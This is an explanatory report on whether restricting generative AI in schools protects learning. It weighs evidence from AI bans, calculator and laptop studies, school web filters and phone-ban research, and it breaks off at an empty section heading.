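# Restricting AI in Schools: Evidence on Learning and Cheating

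## How schools restrict AI and what would count as success

Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT that writes text, solves problems or makes images on request. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, schools have had to decide how much students may use generative AI, because the same program can explain a quadratic equation or do the whole exercise for them. Some schools block it, some shift marks to supervised exams, and some teach with it. A restriction is any rule or technical block that limits students' use, and a ban is the strictest kind.

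*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Los Angeles school district banned generative AI on its devices for one year for all of its roughly 378,000 students. A ninth-grader there can't open ChatGPT on her school laptop, but at home she can still use it on her phone to photograph her algebra worksheet and copy out the answers. The ban may only change which device she uses, or the inconvenience of switching may lead her to do half the worksheet herself. Whether the ban helps her learn algebra depends on how often each of these happens.

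Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70% said they use AI for schoolwork, in class or at home. Of those users, a quarter said they sometimes hand in an AI answer unchanged, and 77% said they use AI for help short of a direct answer, such as checking finished work.

### Bans, supervised assessment and integrated use

A school can enforce an AI ban on its laptops and network and, if it also collects phones, in the classroom. This can keep chatbots out of a lesson in which students are learning to write a paragraph, but not out of students' homes. A school can forbid AI for homework too, but it then relies on teachers to recognise work done by AI and on students to know the rule and obey it. In Common Sense Media's survey, 23% of teens said their school bans AI, while 35% did not know or did not understand their school's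 rules.

Supervised assessment is marked work that students do under the eye of staff, where the school can exclude or control outside help. Unsupervised assessment includes homework, coursework, take-home essays and most online quizzes. The head of the UK's qualifications regulator has warned about AI cheating, especially in coursework, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Supervision is the obvious way to protect marks, but it does not directly prevent homework outsourcing, in which a student has AI do an assignment and so skips the practice the teacher set it for. It may discourage outsourcing indirectly, since copied homework adds little to a student's grade when the exam carries the marks, but only for students who think that far ahead. Supervision also limits what schools can assess, because a long research essay does not fit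 into an exam.

In integrated use, a teacher directs the use of AI in lessons or assignments and states the rules. The tool often has guardrails, which are design limits such as giving hints instead of answers. Unlike bans and exams, this approach tries to shape how students use AI. Its weakness is that students can still easily open an ordinary chatbot, which lets them do less work. Common Sense Media found that 68% of teens who use AI for schoolwork use general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% use purpose-built tutors.

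A school can combine these approaches, for example by blocking AI for younger students, teaching with it in the upper years and examining everyone on paper. This is a reasonable policy, but it makes it hard to tell which measure caused any effect.

### Why a better homework mark is not evidence of learning

A mark on AI-assisted homework measures what the student and the software achieved together. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) distinguish performance from learning, which such a mark does not separate. Performance is what an observer sees while someone does a task, with whatever support is available. Learning is a lasting change, which shows when the person later remembers the material or applies it to something new without the support. Their example is a student who crams, does well on a test the next morning,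 and cannot use the material later.

Students can even produce better work while learning less. Memory researchers use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down during practice but improve retention afterwards. *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* examines one of these, retrieval practice. People who try to recall something they have studied often remember it longer than people who reread it. Homework largely serves to make students do this recall. If a chatbot supplies the answer, the homework looks better, but the student skips the effort that would have fixed the material in memory.

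*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a large study of a maths placement test used by more than 400 American colleges, found that the results of supervised and unsupervised students diverged. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things about on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 25% in supervised sittings and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. A college that looked only at its unsupervised results would have concluded that students were getting much better at word problems. The supervised estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Four of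 the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells the test, though it is hard to see what the company gains from this result.

Researchers usually judge an AI policy by a closed-book exam, which students take without notes, devices or AI, so the results reflect what they can do on their own. These exams favour what can be tested in an hour or two, and they cannot show whether students have learned to use AI well, which some schools now count among their aims. An exam at the end of the week may also measure little more than cramming, so the better studies test students again after a delay.

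### How researchers measure an effect

Different studies use different exams, so a gain of five points is hard to interpret without knowing how widely scores usually vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. If a class averages 70 with an SD of 10, and the scores follow the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of the students score between 60 and 80. A method that raises the average to 72 has an effect of 0.2 SD. Measuring gains in SDs makes it possible to compare results from tests with different scales. Yan and colleagues discuss a pooled analysis of 69 studies in which ChatGPT and similar tools raised students' "academic performance" by 0.7 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the top quarter. They suspect that the gain mostly reflects success on the task at hand.

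Randomised trials are the strongest design for showing what caused a difference. Researchers assign people to conditions by chance, which spreads ability, motivation and home background roughly evenly across the groups. A later gap in scores then comes either from the condition or from luck, and statisticians can work out how big a gap luck would produce. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial with nearly a thousand high school maths students. Students who practised with a plain chatbot earned practice grades 48% higher than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them after the researchers took the chatbot away. Students who used a version with guardrails largely avoided this loss.

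A trial like this measures the effect of giving students a tool, whereas a ban tries to take away one they already have. Districts usually impose a ban on all their schools on the same day, which leaves no comparison group within the district. Researchers then resort to difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group.

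The second group matters because AI use is rising anyway. The education news site K-12 Dive reported that, in surveys by the research organisation RAND, the share of middle schoolers using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025. If a school banned AI that summer and its own share rose from 30% to 40% over the same period, the ban may have kept use six points lower than it would otherwise have been. Without the national figures for comparison, the ban would seem to have failed.

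The method is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy, and schools that ban AI may well be the ones where use was climbing fastest. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, applied it to more than 500,000 grades at one large research university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of work that AI can do, such as writing and coding, which made those grades less informative about students. The rise was larger where homework counted for more.

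### What has to be true for a ban to protect learning

A ban protects learning only if unrestricted AI use harms it, the ban reduces students' total AI use, and students spend the freed time practicing. If any of these conditions isn't met, exam results stay the same or fall.

AI harms learning in some settings but not in others. The trial by Bastani and colleagues found harm, as did Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, where Chinese students who took up AI got better homework marks but lower closed-book scores. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. Students with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted for those who used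 AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. A ban therefore needs to stop students from outsourcing their work, but a block on the school network also stops the tutoring. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, which reports on an international test of 15-year-olds, shows a gap of about 20 points in science between AI users and non-users, but this may partly reflect which students choose to use AI, so such surveys can't settle whether AI harms learning.

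Rismanchian and colleagues also measured how long students spent learning each type of problem on the same company's maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. On this evidence, the case for a ban is weakest for the youngest students, although they may have had less access to chatbots so far. New York City's 2026 ban nevertheless covers children up to eighth grade and leaves high schoolers some approved tools. A district may have other reasons to keep young children away from chatbots.

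The last condition, that freed time goes into practice, gets the least attention. Rismanchian and colleagues show that practice time shrank as AI spread, but blocking AI in school may not bring that time back. A student who cannot use a chatbot may work through the problems, but she may also copy from a friend or leave the sheet blank, and she would learn no more from leaving it blank than from copying.

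### Displacement

Displacement is the movement of a restricted behaviour to another place, time, tool or person, so that its total falls less than its visible part. With AI it can take four routes:

- **To personal devices.** The student stays at her desk and takes out a phone with its own data connection.
- **To home.** She leaves the assignment until the evening, when no filter applies.
- **To other sources of answers.** These include classmates, older siblings, paid writers and answer websites. An ordinary search engine may be enough, since Common Sense Media's testers found that Google's AI Mode completed every homework assignment they gave it. A filter that blocks ChatGPT and leaves search open may block very little.
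- **Into the exam room.** This route opens when a school moves marks into supervised exams. Copied homework then earns nothing, and a hidden phone in the exam earns more than it used to.

A simple formula shows how much displacement matters. Let s be the share of students' AI use that happens at school, r the proportion by which a ban cuts that use, and d the part of the cut that reappears elsewhere. Then:

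fall in total use = s × r × (1 − d)

In a hypothetical class, students use AI for a total of 100 hours a week, 20 of them at school (s = 0.2). A ban removes 80% of the school use (r = 0.8), or 16 hours, but students shift half of those hours to phones and home (d = 0.5). Total use therefore falls by only 8 hours, or 8%, although the ban looks 80% successful inside the school.

Because only a share s of AI use happens at school, even a perfect block with no displacement would cut total use by just 20% in this class. If 60% of use happened at school, the same ban would cut the total by 24%. The value of d can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if the ban leads students to think AI is off limits at home too, and above 1 if students who learn to get round the block then use AI more than before.

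The formula counts hours but ignores what students do in them. This is a real weakness because an hour of copying is different from an hour of being quizzed. Still, the formula can be combined with an estimate of AI's effect on learning. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that unrestricted AI use lowers closed-book exam scores by 0.2 SD and that the harm is proportional to use. A ban that cut use by 8% would then raise scores by 0.016 SD, if students spent all the freed time on practice. On the test with an average of 70 and an SD of 10, that is about a sixth of a mark.

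Measured values of s and d are hard to find. School use is probably not trivial. *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours* (Modan, 2026) describes a Fordham Institute report in which just over three-quarters of high school students admitted to misusing technology during the school day, but that figure covers all technology and does not measure the share of AI use that happens at school. On displacement, Common Sense Media found that 44% of teens who use AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device, and that 59% of those had switched to their own phone or laptop. This means about a quarter of teens who use AI for schoolwork have gone around a block at least once. The 59% cannot be used as d because it is a share of students, so a student who switched once counts the same as one who switches daily.

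The most direct comparison comes from *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, a November 2025 survey by the USC Center for Applied Research in Education that included 348 teens. Roughly a third said their school bans AI altogether, and these teens used AI for schoolwork about as much as teens at other schools. The formula predicts this result if s is small or d is large. The same result would also appear if schools with heavy AI use were the most likely to ban it. With only about 115 teens at schools with bans, the survey could also miss a difference of several percentage points.

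A district's web filter can show that AI use on the school network fell by 16 hours, but not that 8 of those hours moved to phones and bedrooms. To find that out, the district has to ask students what they do at home. To learn whether cutting the other 8 hours helped, it has to look at what students can do in a closed-book exam.

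## Calculators, laptops and blocked websites

Before chatbots, schools restricted calculators, laptops and websites, and researchers compared students who had these tools with students who did not. Their results apply to AI only where the older tool caused harm in the same way. Whether they apply therefore depends on which part of the work each tool took over and whether students could still use it at home.

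### Calculators in lessons and in tests

In 1974 a basic calculator cost nearly $50 and few classrooms had one, but within a few years the price fell so far that almost every home did. Schools were slower to adopt them. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, reports that in the early 1980s fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let students use calculators in maths lessons. The worry was that children who used them would never learn long division.

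Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, tested that worry with a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to one scale and averages them. He combined 79 reports covering kindergarten to Grade 12 and published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Ellington later did a meta-analysis of 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. Most of the studies compared students who learned with calculators to students who learned the same maths without them.

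Some researchers let the calculator group use calculators in the test, and others did not. Only the test without calculators shows what the students had learned. The table gives the effect of calculator lessons on basic skills, such as computation, in both kinds of test. The breakdown of Hembree's results by ability comes from Ellington's review of his work.

| Students | Test without calculators, Hembree | Test without calculators, Ellington | Test with calculators, Hembree | Test with calculators, Ellington |
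|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | No gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Average ability | Gain, except a loss in Grade 4 | Gain in high school, no change in earlier grades | Gain | Gain |
| High ability | No gain | No change | No change | Gain |

Most students therefore lost nothing when researchers took the calculator away, and some had improved. Ellington also found better problem solving in both kinds of test, and both meta-analyses found that calculator users had a better attitude to maths.

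The exception was Grade 4, when children are nine or ten. Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use in that grade appeared to damage basic skills. Ellington found no such loss, but the evidence is weakest for the youngest children. Brookings (2016) points out that fewer than 20% of the studies in Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis included children in fourth grade or below, the years in which schools teach basic arithmetic. Hembree had very few studies of children below Grade 3.

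Many of the early calculator experiments were small and short, so their average result could still be wrong. Ellington found too few delayed tests to say whether the skills lasted.

Bastani and colleagues also took the tool away before the test, and their students who had used the plain chatbot did worse. The results probably differ because a chatbot does more of the problem than a calculator does. Suppose a question asks how many 12-seat minibuses are needed to take 150 children on a trip. A child with a calculator still has to see that the question calls for division and decide what an answer of 12.5 minibuses means. A chatbot given the same question does both steps for the child and returns "13 minibuses" with a sentence of explanation.

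This may also explain the loss in Grade 4. Calculators do the computation, which is what math lessons in the early grades are meant to teach. By Grade 10 computation is a small part of the lesson, and using a calculator leaves time for the rest. A chatbot can do the work that students are supposed to be learning in almost any subject at any age. The calculator evidence gives most reason to worry about young children, but Rismanchian and colleagues found that practice time after ChatGPT's release fell most in high school. A district that applied its old calculator rules to chatbots, strict for young children and relaxed for teenagers, could protect the wrong group.

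Children could also use calculators at home whatever the school did. A Virginia Tech thesis, *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, describes a nine-week experiment with 171 sixth-graders, of whom 113 used calculators in class and 58 used only pencil and paper. Ten of the 58 (17%) later admitted using calculators at home during the experiment, and others may have done so without admitting it. The calculator classes gained more in computation and in understanding of concepts, whether or not these ten were included in the analysis. Displacement did little damage here because calculators were not doing much harm.

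### Exam papers without a calculator

At first, teachers and testing boards wrote questions on which a calculator would give no advantage, according to reviews from 1978 and 1993 that Ellington cites. Many school systems later split exams into parts with and without calculators. In England, students who sit the GCSE in mathematics, usually at 16, take one paper without a calculator and two with one. The SAT, an American college entrance test, also had a section without calculators from 2016, but the digital version that American students began taking in 2024 allows them throughout.

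A split exam, with one paper that forbids calculators, does not require anyone to police homework. Students know from the start of the school year that they will lose marks on that paper if they rely on a calculator for all their fractions. Teachers can still use calculators freely in lessons where arithmetic would only slow the class down. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, because Hembree and Ellington compared ways of teaching, and neither measured whether students practise more arithmetic when part of the exam forbids calculators.

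Schools that move marks into supervised exams because of AI are adopting the first half of this arrangement, but the second half is harder to copy. An examiner can set harder questions on a calculator paper because the calculator does only the arithmetic, leaving the rest of the maths to the student. On a paper that allowed a chatbot, the examiner would have to find questions that the chatbot could not simply answer.

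### Laptops at West Point

A laptop can distract a student during a lecture, which is a different harm from doing her work for her. Carter, Greenberg and Walker (2017), in *The impact of computer usage on academic performance*, measured this harm in a randomised trial at West Point, the US military academy, where all three worked. The trial covered 726 second-year students in 50 classrooms of an introductory economics course.

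Some classrooms banned laptops and tablets. Others let students use both freely, although a professor could stop someone who was blatantly distracted. The rest allowed only tablets, which had to lie flat on the desk where the professor could see the screen. Every professor in the trial taught at least one classroom with the ban and at least one without it. Students could not choose their professor and did not learn their classroom's rule until the first day. Better teachers or more motivated students in one group are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

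All students took the same final exam on a computer. Software marked the multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On these, students in classrooms that allowed devices scored 0.18 SD (about 1.7 marks out of 100) lower than students in classrooms that banned them. The gap was 0.18 SD where students could use devices freely and 0.17 SD where tablets had to lie flat.

The result for flat tablets is surprising, because the rule roughly halved device use but the loss was almost the same. The professors recorded who used a device in three lessons each semester. In the unrestricted classrooms 81% of students used one at least once, compared with 39% in the flat-tablet classrooms. Carter and colleagues suggest that tablets may tempt students to open messages and phone-style apps, or that students were not used to taking notes on them. The trial was too small to detect a difference of less than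 about 0.15 SD between the two rules, so the flat-tablet rule may have helped somewhat. But it clearly did not remove the harm, and schools can't assume that making screens visible to the teacher will.

The researchers found no effect on the essay questions. This is weak evidence about whether laptops harm writing, because differences between the professors marking the exams explained 33% of the variation in essay scores, compared with 3% in multiple-choice scores. The loss looked larger among men and among students with high college entrance scores, but these differences could be due to chance.

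In the second semester, all students, including those under the ban, had to bring computers to four lessons on personal finance. Students from the two kinds of classroom did equally well on the six exam questions about those lessons. If the students in the device classrooms had simply been weaker, they should have done worse on these questions too.

The ban covered only the lesson, and every student owned a laptop and could use it all evening. The ban still helped because the lecture and discussion that a distracted student misses take place only in class. In the displacement formula, s was close to 1 because nearly all of the harmful use happened at school. West Point also forbids mobile phones during lessons, so students could not easily switch to them. In an ordinary school, a student who has to shut her laptop may take out her phone, which would make the gain smaller unless the school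 also restricts phones.

The trial supports closing the chatbot while the teacher is explaining something, for the same reason it supports closing a shopping site. It does not address students having AI do their homework after the lesson. Carter and colleagues also warn that their result does not apply to lessons in which the teacher uses laptops deliberately. They cite an experiment in which primary school children gained 0.30 SD in maths after receiving an internet-connected computer lab and adaptive learning software, which adjusts the exercises to the child.

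West Point is an unusual college. Class rank affects a student's first military posting, and no economics class has more than 18 students. Carter and colleagues argue that laptops could do as much harm or more elsewhere, since less motivated students in larger classes would be more easily distracted. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and schoolchildren differ from the students in the trial even more than other college students do.

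### School broadband in Portugal

Web filters are the restriction most similar to today's AI blocks. The best evidence on filters and grades comes from Portugal, where schools adopted broadband in the 2000s. *Broadband in School* (Belo, Ferreira and Telang, 2014) followed all the country's middle schools from 2005 to 2009 and compared their broadband use with their results in the national ninth-grade exams.

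The researchers looked at how each school's results changed as its broadband use changed, rather than simply comparing schools with heavy and light use. A simple comparison would mislead, because a well-run school might both use the internet more and get better results. Tracking each school over time removes the effect of any trait that stays the same, but not of changes such as a new head teacher who buys computers and also improves the teaching. To deal with these, the researchers used the distance between the school and its provider's local exchange. A longer line gives a worse connection and so less use, but distance should not affect exam results in any other way. If schools closer to the exchange do worse in exams, broadband use is the likely cause.

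Grades fell by 0.78 SD over the four years for a school with average broadband use. That is more than four times the West Point effect, but the two figures may not be comparable. The researchers followed schools, and school averages vary much less than individual students' scores, so a modest drop in marks can look large if the SD is that of the school averages. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

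Students did relatively better in schools that blocked websites such as YouTube, which fits the idea that entertainment caused much of the damage. Among these older cases, this is the closest to a test of a web filter. It is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, because schools that block YouTube may also have stricter teachers or quieter classrooms, which could raise grades on their own. "Relatively better" can also mean a smaller loss, so the finding does not show that broadband improved grades in schools that blocked these sites.

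It is less clear which students lost most. An earlier version of the study, *Broadband in Schools* (Belo, Ferreira and Telang, 2010), reported more harm to boys than to girls, and the most harm in schools that were doing worst before broadband arrived. The 2014 paper reports harm regardless of gender, subject or school quality. Both can be true if all groups lost and some lost more, but a district should not count on a filter to narrow the gap between strong and weak schools.

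Students could watch the blocked videos at home if the family had an internet connection. Belo, Ferreira and Telang (2016) argue that broadband in a school can lead nearby households to adopt it, partly because students show adults at home what it is good for. Home access to YouTube mattered less for grades than home access to AI would, because watching videos takes up free time and perhaps some homework time, while AI can write the homework.

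Blocking has also become technically harder. A school could stop students watching YouTube by blocking one address, but search engines now have chatbots built in, so a filter has to separate two functions of the same website. Even a filter that managed this would work only during the school day, which helps keep YouTube out of lessons but does little to stop students using AI to do their homework.

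## Phone bans and what they changed

Researchers have measured phone bans more thoroughly than any other school restriction on technology. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 about two-thirds of American states and more than half of the world's countries had passed laws limiting students' phones at school. Phones distract students, as laptops did at West Point. Since late 2022 students have also been able to use chatbots on them, so a phone ban partly bans AI during school hours.

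### Lockable pouches

Allcott and colleagues studied lockable pouches, one of the strictest kinds of ban. Students seal their phones in a magnetically locked fabric pouch when they arrive at school, carry it all day and open it at a magnetic base when they leave. Nearly 5,000 American schools used pouches by 2026. Yondr, the main manufacturer, gave the researchers records of which schools had bought them and when. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

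Schools adopted pouches in different years, so the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. They compared each year's adopters with similar schools that had no pouches, calculated a separate effect for each year from adoption on, and averaged the results. A simpler method that pools all schools and years can end up comparing late adopters with early ones, whose results the pouches may still be changing.

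Pouch schools were more often in cities than other schools (58% against 27%) and had much lower test scores. To get a fair comparison, the researchers gave more weight to schools without pouches that resembled the pouch schools in size, location, ethnic mix and poverty. The weighting did not use test scores, but it left the two groups with almost the same earlier scores, and their results moved in parallel before the pouches arrived.

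In a national survey, teachers at schools that adopted phone pouches estimated that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, though they gave the earlier figure from memory. Phone use also fell by 25 percentage points at schools without pouches, some of which had tightened their rules in milder ways, so the pouches may explain only about 23 points of the 48-point drop.

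The researchers also counted location pings, the signals a phone sends when an app asks where it is. Pings between 10 and 11 in the morning fell by about 16% in the first year and roughly 30% by the third, compared with similar schools. These counts include teachers' phones and some phones switched on inside a pouch, so students' use probably fell by more.

The table gives the average effect on test scores over the first three years. The researchers worked with school averages, so the figures here are roughly halved, following their rule, to convert them to student-level standard deviations.

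| Schools | Maths and English together | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| High schools | +0.013 | +0.024 | +0.006 |
| Middle schools | −0.012 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

The average effect is practically zero, and the study is large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 0.008 SD, which is less than a tenth of a mark on a test with an SD of 10. The high school gain in maths is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only a quarter of a mark on the same test.

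A perfect ban might do more, since some students still used their phones. Assuming that scores rise in proportion to the cut in phone use, Allcott and colleagues estimated that ending use completely would add at most 0.01 SD if the pouches had removed 80% of it, and at most 0.04 SD if they had removed only 20%.

Even that is far below the 0.18 SD that West Point students lost in classrooms that allowed laptops. One likely reason is that a pouch holds only the phone. A student can still open a video on a school laptop or chat to the person next to her, whereas West Point students under the ban had neither a laptop nor a phone. Students at pouch schools did not report paying more attention in class. This is weak evidence, though, because reported attention in the two groups of schools was already diverging before the pouches were introduced.

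Middle schools may have done slightly worse because they had the trouble of enforcing the ban but gained less from it. Phone activity fell less there than in high schools. In a 2024 Pew survey, 33% of middle school teachers called phone distraction a major problem, compared with 72% of high school teachers. Younger students may also be quicker to replace phones with other disruptions. The researchers present these explanations as speculation.

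Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and then fell back. Teachers may have been punishing students for breaking the new rule, or students without phones may have got into more trouble with one another. Students' reported well-being fell by 0.2 SD in the first year and was 0.16 SD above its starting level by the third. The fall and the rise come mostly from different schools, so they may not mean that schools adjusted. Schools that adopted pouches in 2023 had little change at first and improved later. Schools that adopted them in 2025 had a large first-year fall, and the researchers could follow them for only that year, so it is still unknown whether they will recover.

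Even so, the share of teachers satisfied with their school's phone policy rose from 26% to 75% at schools that adopted the pouches. *Do Student Cellphone Bans Improve Academic Achievement?* (Klein, 2026) describes a survey of 596 educators, about two-thirds of whom said phone restrictions had a positive effect on learning and behaviour. They may be noticing calmer lessons, which don't necessarily raise test scores. They may also be seeing learning that state tests miss. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the pouch researchers, raised this second possibility in an interview for *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026).

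### A district-wide ban in Florida

In 2023, Florida became the first American state to restrict phones in all its public schools, with a law that banned them during lessons. One urban district, among the ten largest in the country, went further and required students to keep phones silenced in their bags all day, including at lunch. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) follows that district for the year before the ban and two years after it. Figlio and Özek (2026) report that a 2025 law extended the state ban to the whole day in elementary and middle schools.

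Every school in the district started the ban on the same day, so the researchers had no schools without a ban to compare. They compared the third of schools where students had used phones most with the third where they had used them least, since a ban should have more effect where students use phones more. To estimate student phone use, they counted the phones active at each school on ordinary days and subtracted the number active on teacher workdays, when staff come in and students stay home. After the ban began, student phone activity across the district fell to about a third of its earlier level, while activity elsewhere in the county hardly changed.

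In the second year, test scores rose by 0.6 percentiles more in the high-use schools than in the low-use schools. A gain of one percentile means scoring above one more student in every 100 nationally. On the spring test, which counts towards school ratings and students' promotion to the next grade, the gain was 1.1 percentiles. Boys gained 1.4, and middle and high school students gained 1.3. The researchers found no clear gain for girls or for elementary school students. In Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch*, Figlio called the gains "meaningful but not game-changing."

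Unexcused absences also fell by roughly 5 to 10%, almost entirely in middle and high schools. In an exploratory analysis, Figlio and Özek attribute nearly half of the test score gain in those schools to better attendance. If that is right, much of the benefit came from students being in school more often rather than being less distracted there. It is less clear why a phone ban would improve attendance. The researchers suggest a better school climate but had no direct measure of it.

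The district waited about a month before punishing phone use. Suspensions then rose by 12% over the first year in schools with high phone use relative to schools with low use. In-school suspensions, which keep students in the building but out of lessons, rose by about 20%. Boys accounted for the increase. In-school suspensions rose by about 30% among Black students, with no clear rise among white or Hispanic students. The increase mostly disappeared in the second year, although middle and high schools still gave more out-of-school suspensions. The Hechinger Report notes that the records do not show whether students had first received warnings or lighter punishments.

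Figlio told Chalkbeat that Black students seemed to get fewer of the benefits and more of the disciplinary harm. The evidence is stronger for the disciplinary harm than for the smaller benefits. Black students gained 1.2 percentiles on the second-year spring test, close to the 1.4 for white students, although Black students' average gain across all the tests was too small to distinguish from zero.

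A ban need not lead to suspensions. Chalkbeat also describes an Alabama middle school that kept confiscated phones until a parent collected them and suspended nobody for phone use. According to its former assistant principal, fights became much rarer and the number of students he sent to summer school fell from about 80 to 20. State test scores did not change much. This is one school's account, with no comparison group.

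### Why the two results differ

The gap between the pouch schools and the Florida district is small: a phone ban adds either nothing or about a third of a mark on the test with an SD of 10. The pouch researchers convert 0.9 percentiles to about 0.024 SD, so Florida's best overall result, 1.1 percentiles, is about 0.03 SD.

Part of the difference in results may come from the rules that the bans replaced. About 62% of the pouch schools in the teacher survey already required phones to stay out of sight, much like the rule the Florida district introduced. If most of the benefit comes from having and enforcing such a rule, adding locked pouches would do little. But teachers at pouch schools recalled that most students had been using phones in class before, so the old rule was probably weak. Allcott and colleagues also reran their comparison using only schools that had not changed their phone policy,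 and the average effect stayed close to zero.

Besides restricting phones, Florida's law required districts to block social media on school internet connections, except when a teacher asked for it, and barred TikTok from school devices. Florida students therefore could not easily scroll on a laptop instead, while students at schools that used phone pouches might have been able to.

Another difference is attendance, which accounted for much of the Florida gain but did not improve at pouch schools. The researchers could rule out a rise there of even a tenth of a percentage point.

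The time since the bans began probably does not explain the gap. Florida's gains came mainly in the second year, but scores at pouch schools were, if anything, slightly lower in the second and third years than in the first. Thomas Dee, another of the pouch researchers, is more hopeful. Klein reports that he thinks bans may work better as families come to support them, because schools that adopted pouches recently had small gains.

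The Florida method could understate or overstate the ban's effect. The low-use schools had a ban too, so comparing them with high-use schools leads to an underestimate. But the study has only one school year of data from before the ban, and students in the high-use schools were about 50% more likely to be involved in a disciplinary incident that year. If those schools were about to improve anyway, the estimate would wrongly include that improvement in the ban's effect. The pouch study covers more schools and a longer period before the change, so its estimate for the country as a whole deserves more weight.

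### Phone bans in other countries

Earlier studies, which Allcott and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. Beland and Murphy (2016) found that bans in English schools raised test scores, particularly for low achievers. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) found no academic effect in Sweden. Abrahamsson (2026) found that bans in Norwegian middle schools raised girls' grades and reduced bullying and mental health consultations. All three studies relied on school leaders to recall when their bans began.

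The English bans began in 2012 or earlier, the Swedish ones by 2016 and the Norwegian ones by 2018. A phone in an English classroom in 2012 had no TikTok and no chatbot, so these results may not apply well to phones now. Newer studies also have mixed results. A district-wide ban in Rio de Janeiro raised test scores, while classroom rules in Chile reduced phone use slightly and did not measurably change scores.

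PISA 2025 covers many more countries but cannot isolate the effect of a ban. According to principals, nearly half of 15-year-olds in OECD countries attended schools that did not allow phones on the premises, up from 34% in 2022. In schools with bans, 27% of students said that devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons, compared with 29% in schools that only had formal guidelines on using devices in particular subjects and 32% in schools with neither.

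Schools with phone bans had less distraction but not better science scores. Their students scored 4 points lower on average after the OECD adjusted for family background, and countries where bans spread fastest after 2022 did not improve more than others. The OECD suggests that education systems with weak results may be more likely to ban phones, in which case the low scores would have come before the bans. The five-point gap in distraction is also much smaller than the drop teachers reported at pouch schools. This may be because principals can report that phones are not allowed whether their school uses locked pouches or has a rule that nobody enforces.

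### Phone use after school

In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use*, Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether students who can't use their phones at school make up the time after school. They surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools, of which 20 banned recreational phone use all day and 10 allowed it, mostly at breaks and lunch.

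Pupils at the strict schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total weekday phone use differed from other pupils' by less than a minute. The researchers also found no clear difference in well-being, sleep, classroom behaviour or attainment.

In the displacement formula, d is the share of the cut that reappears elsewhere. These figures put d at about 1, but the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range for the whole-weekday difference runs from 29 minutes less to 32 minutes more at the strict schools, so d could be anywhere from about 0.3, where pupils kept most of the reduction, to 1.8, where they made up far more time than they had lost.

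Goodyear and colleagues compared schools at one point in time, not before and after a ban, so existing differences between the schools may explain the result. Schools whose pupils use their phones heavily may be more likely to ban them. Those pupils could then have the same total phone time as pupils elsewhere even if the ban had reduced it. Pupils at strict schools may also have under-reported their phone use in school, which would make the 40-minute figure too high. Only about one in ten of the schools the researchers approached took part.

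The same team later interviewed 177 pupils, parents and staff at seven schools. The University of Birmingham's *School phone bans or not, digital lives of students affect the school* reports that pupils at strict schools described making up for lost phone time after school, and some gave up sleep, exercise or homework to do it. The interviews can't show how common this is.

American teenagers report less displacement. Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) surveyed a national sample in October 2025 and May 2026 for *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*. Of the teens, 58% said their school's phone rules made no difference to their use outside school, 30% said they used their phones more, and 12% said less. Most parents (78%) also reported no change. These answers suggest that d is probably above 0 but well below 1, though teens were guessing how much they would have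 used their phones without the rules.

Silver and colleagues also found that the rules weakened during the school year. The share of teens who ever used a phone in core classes rose from 28% in October to 42% in May, and 44% said their teachers had become less strict. That share rose by 10 percentage points in schools that banned phones all day and by 18 points in schools with looser rules. In the formula, r, the cut in use at school, therefore shrinks over the year, so a survey in the first month of a ban will overstate its effect.

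### From phones to chatbots

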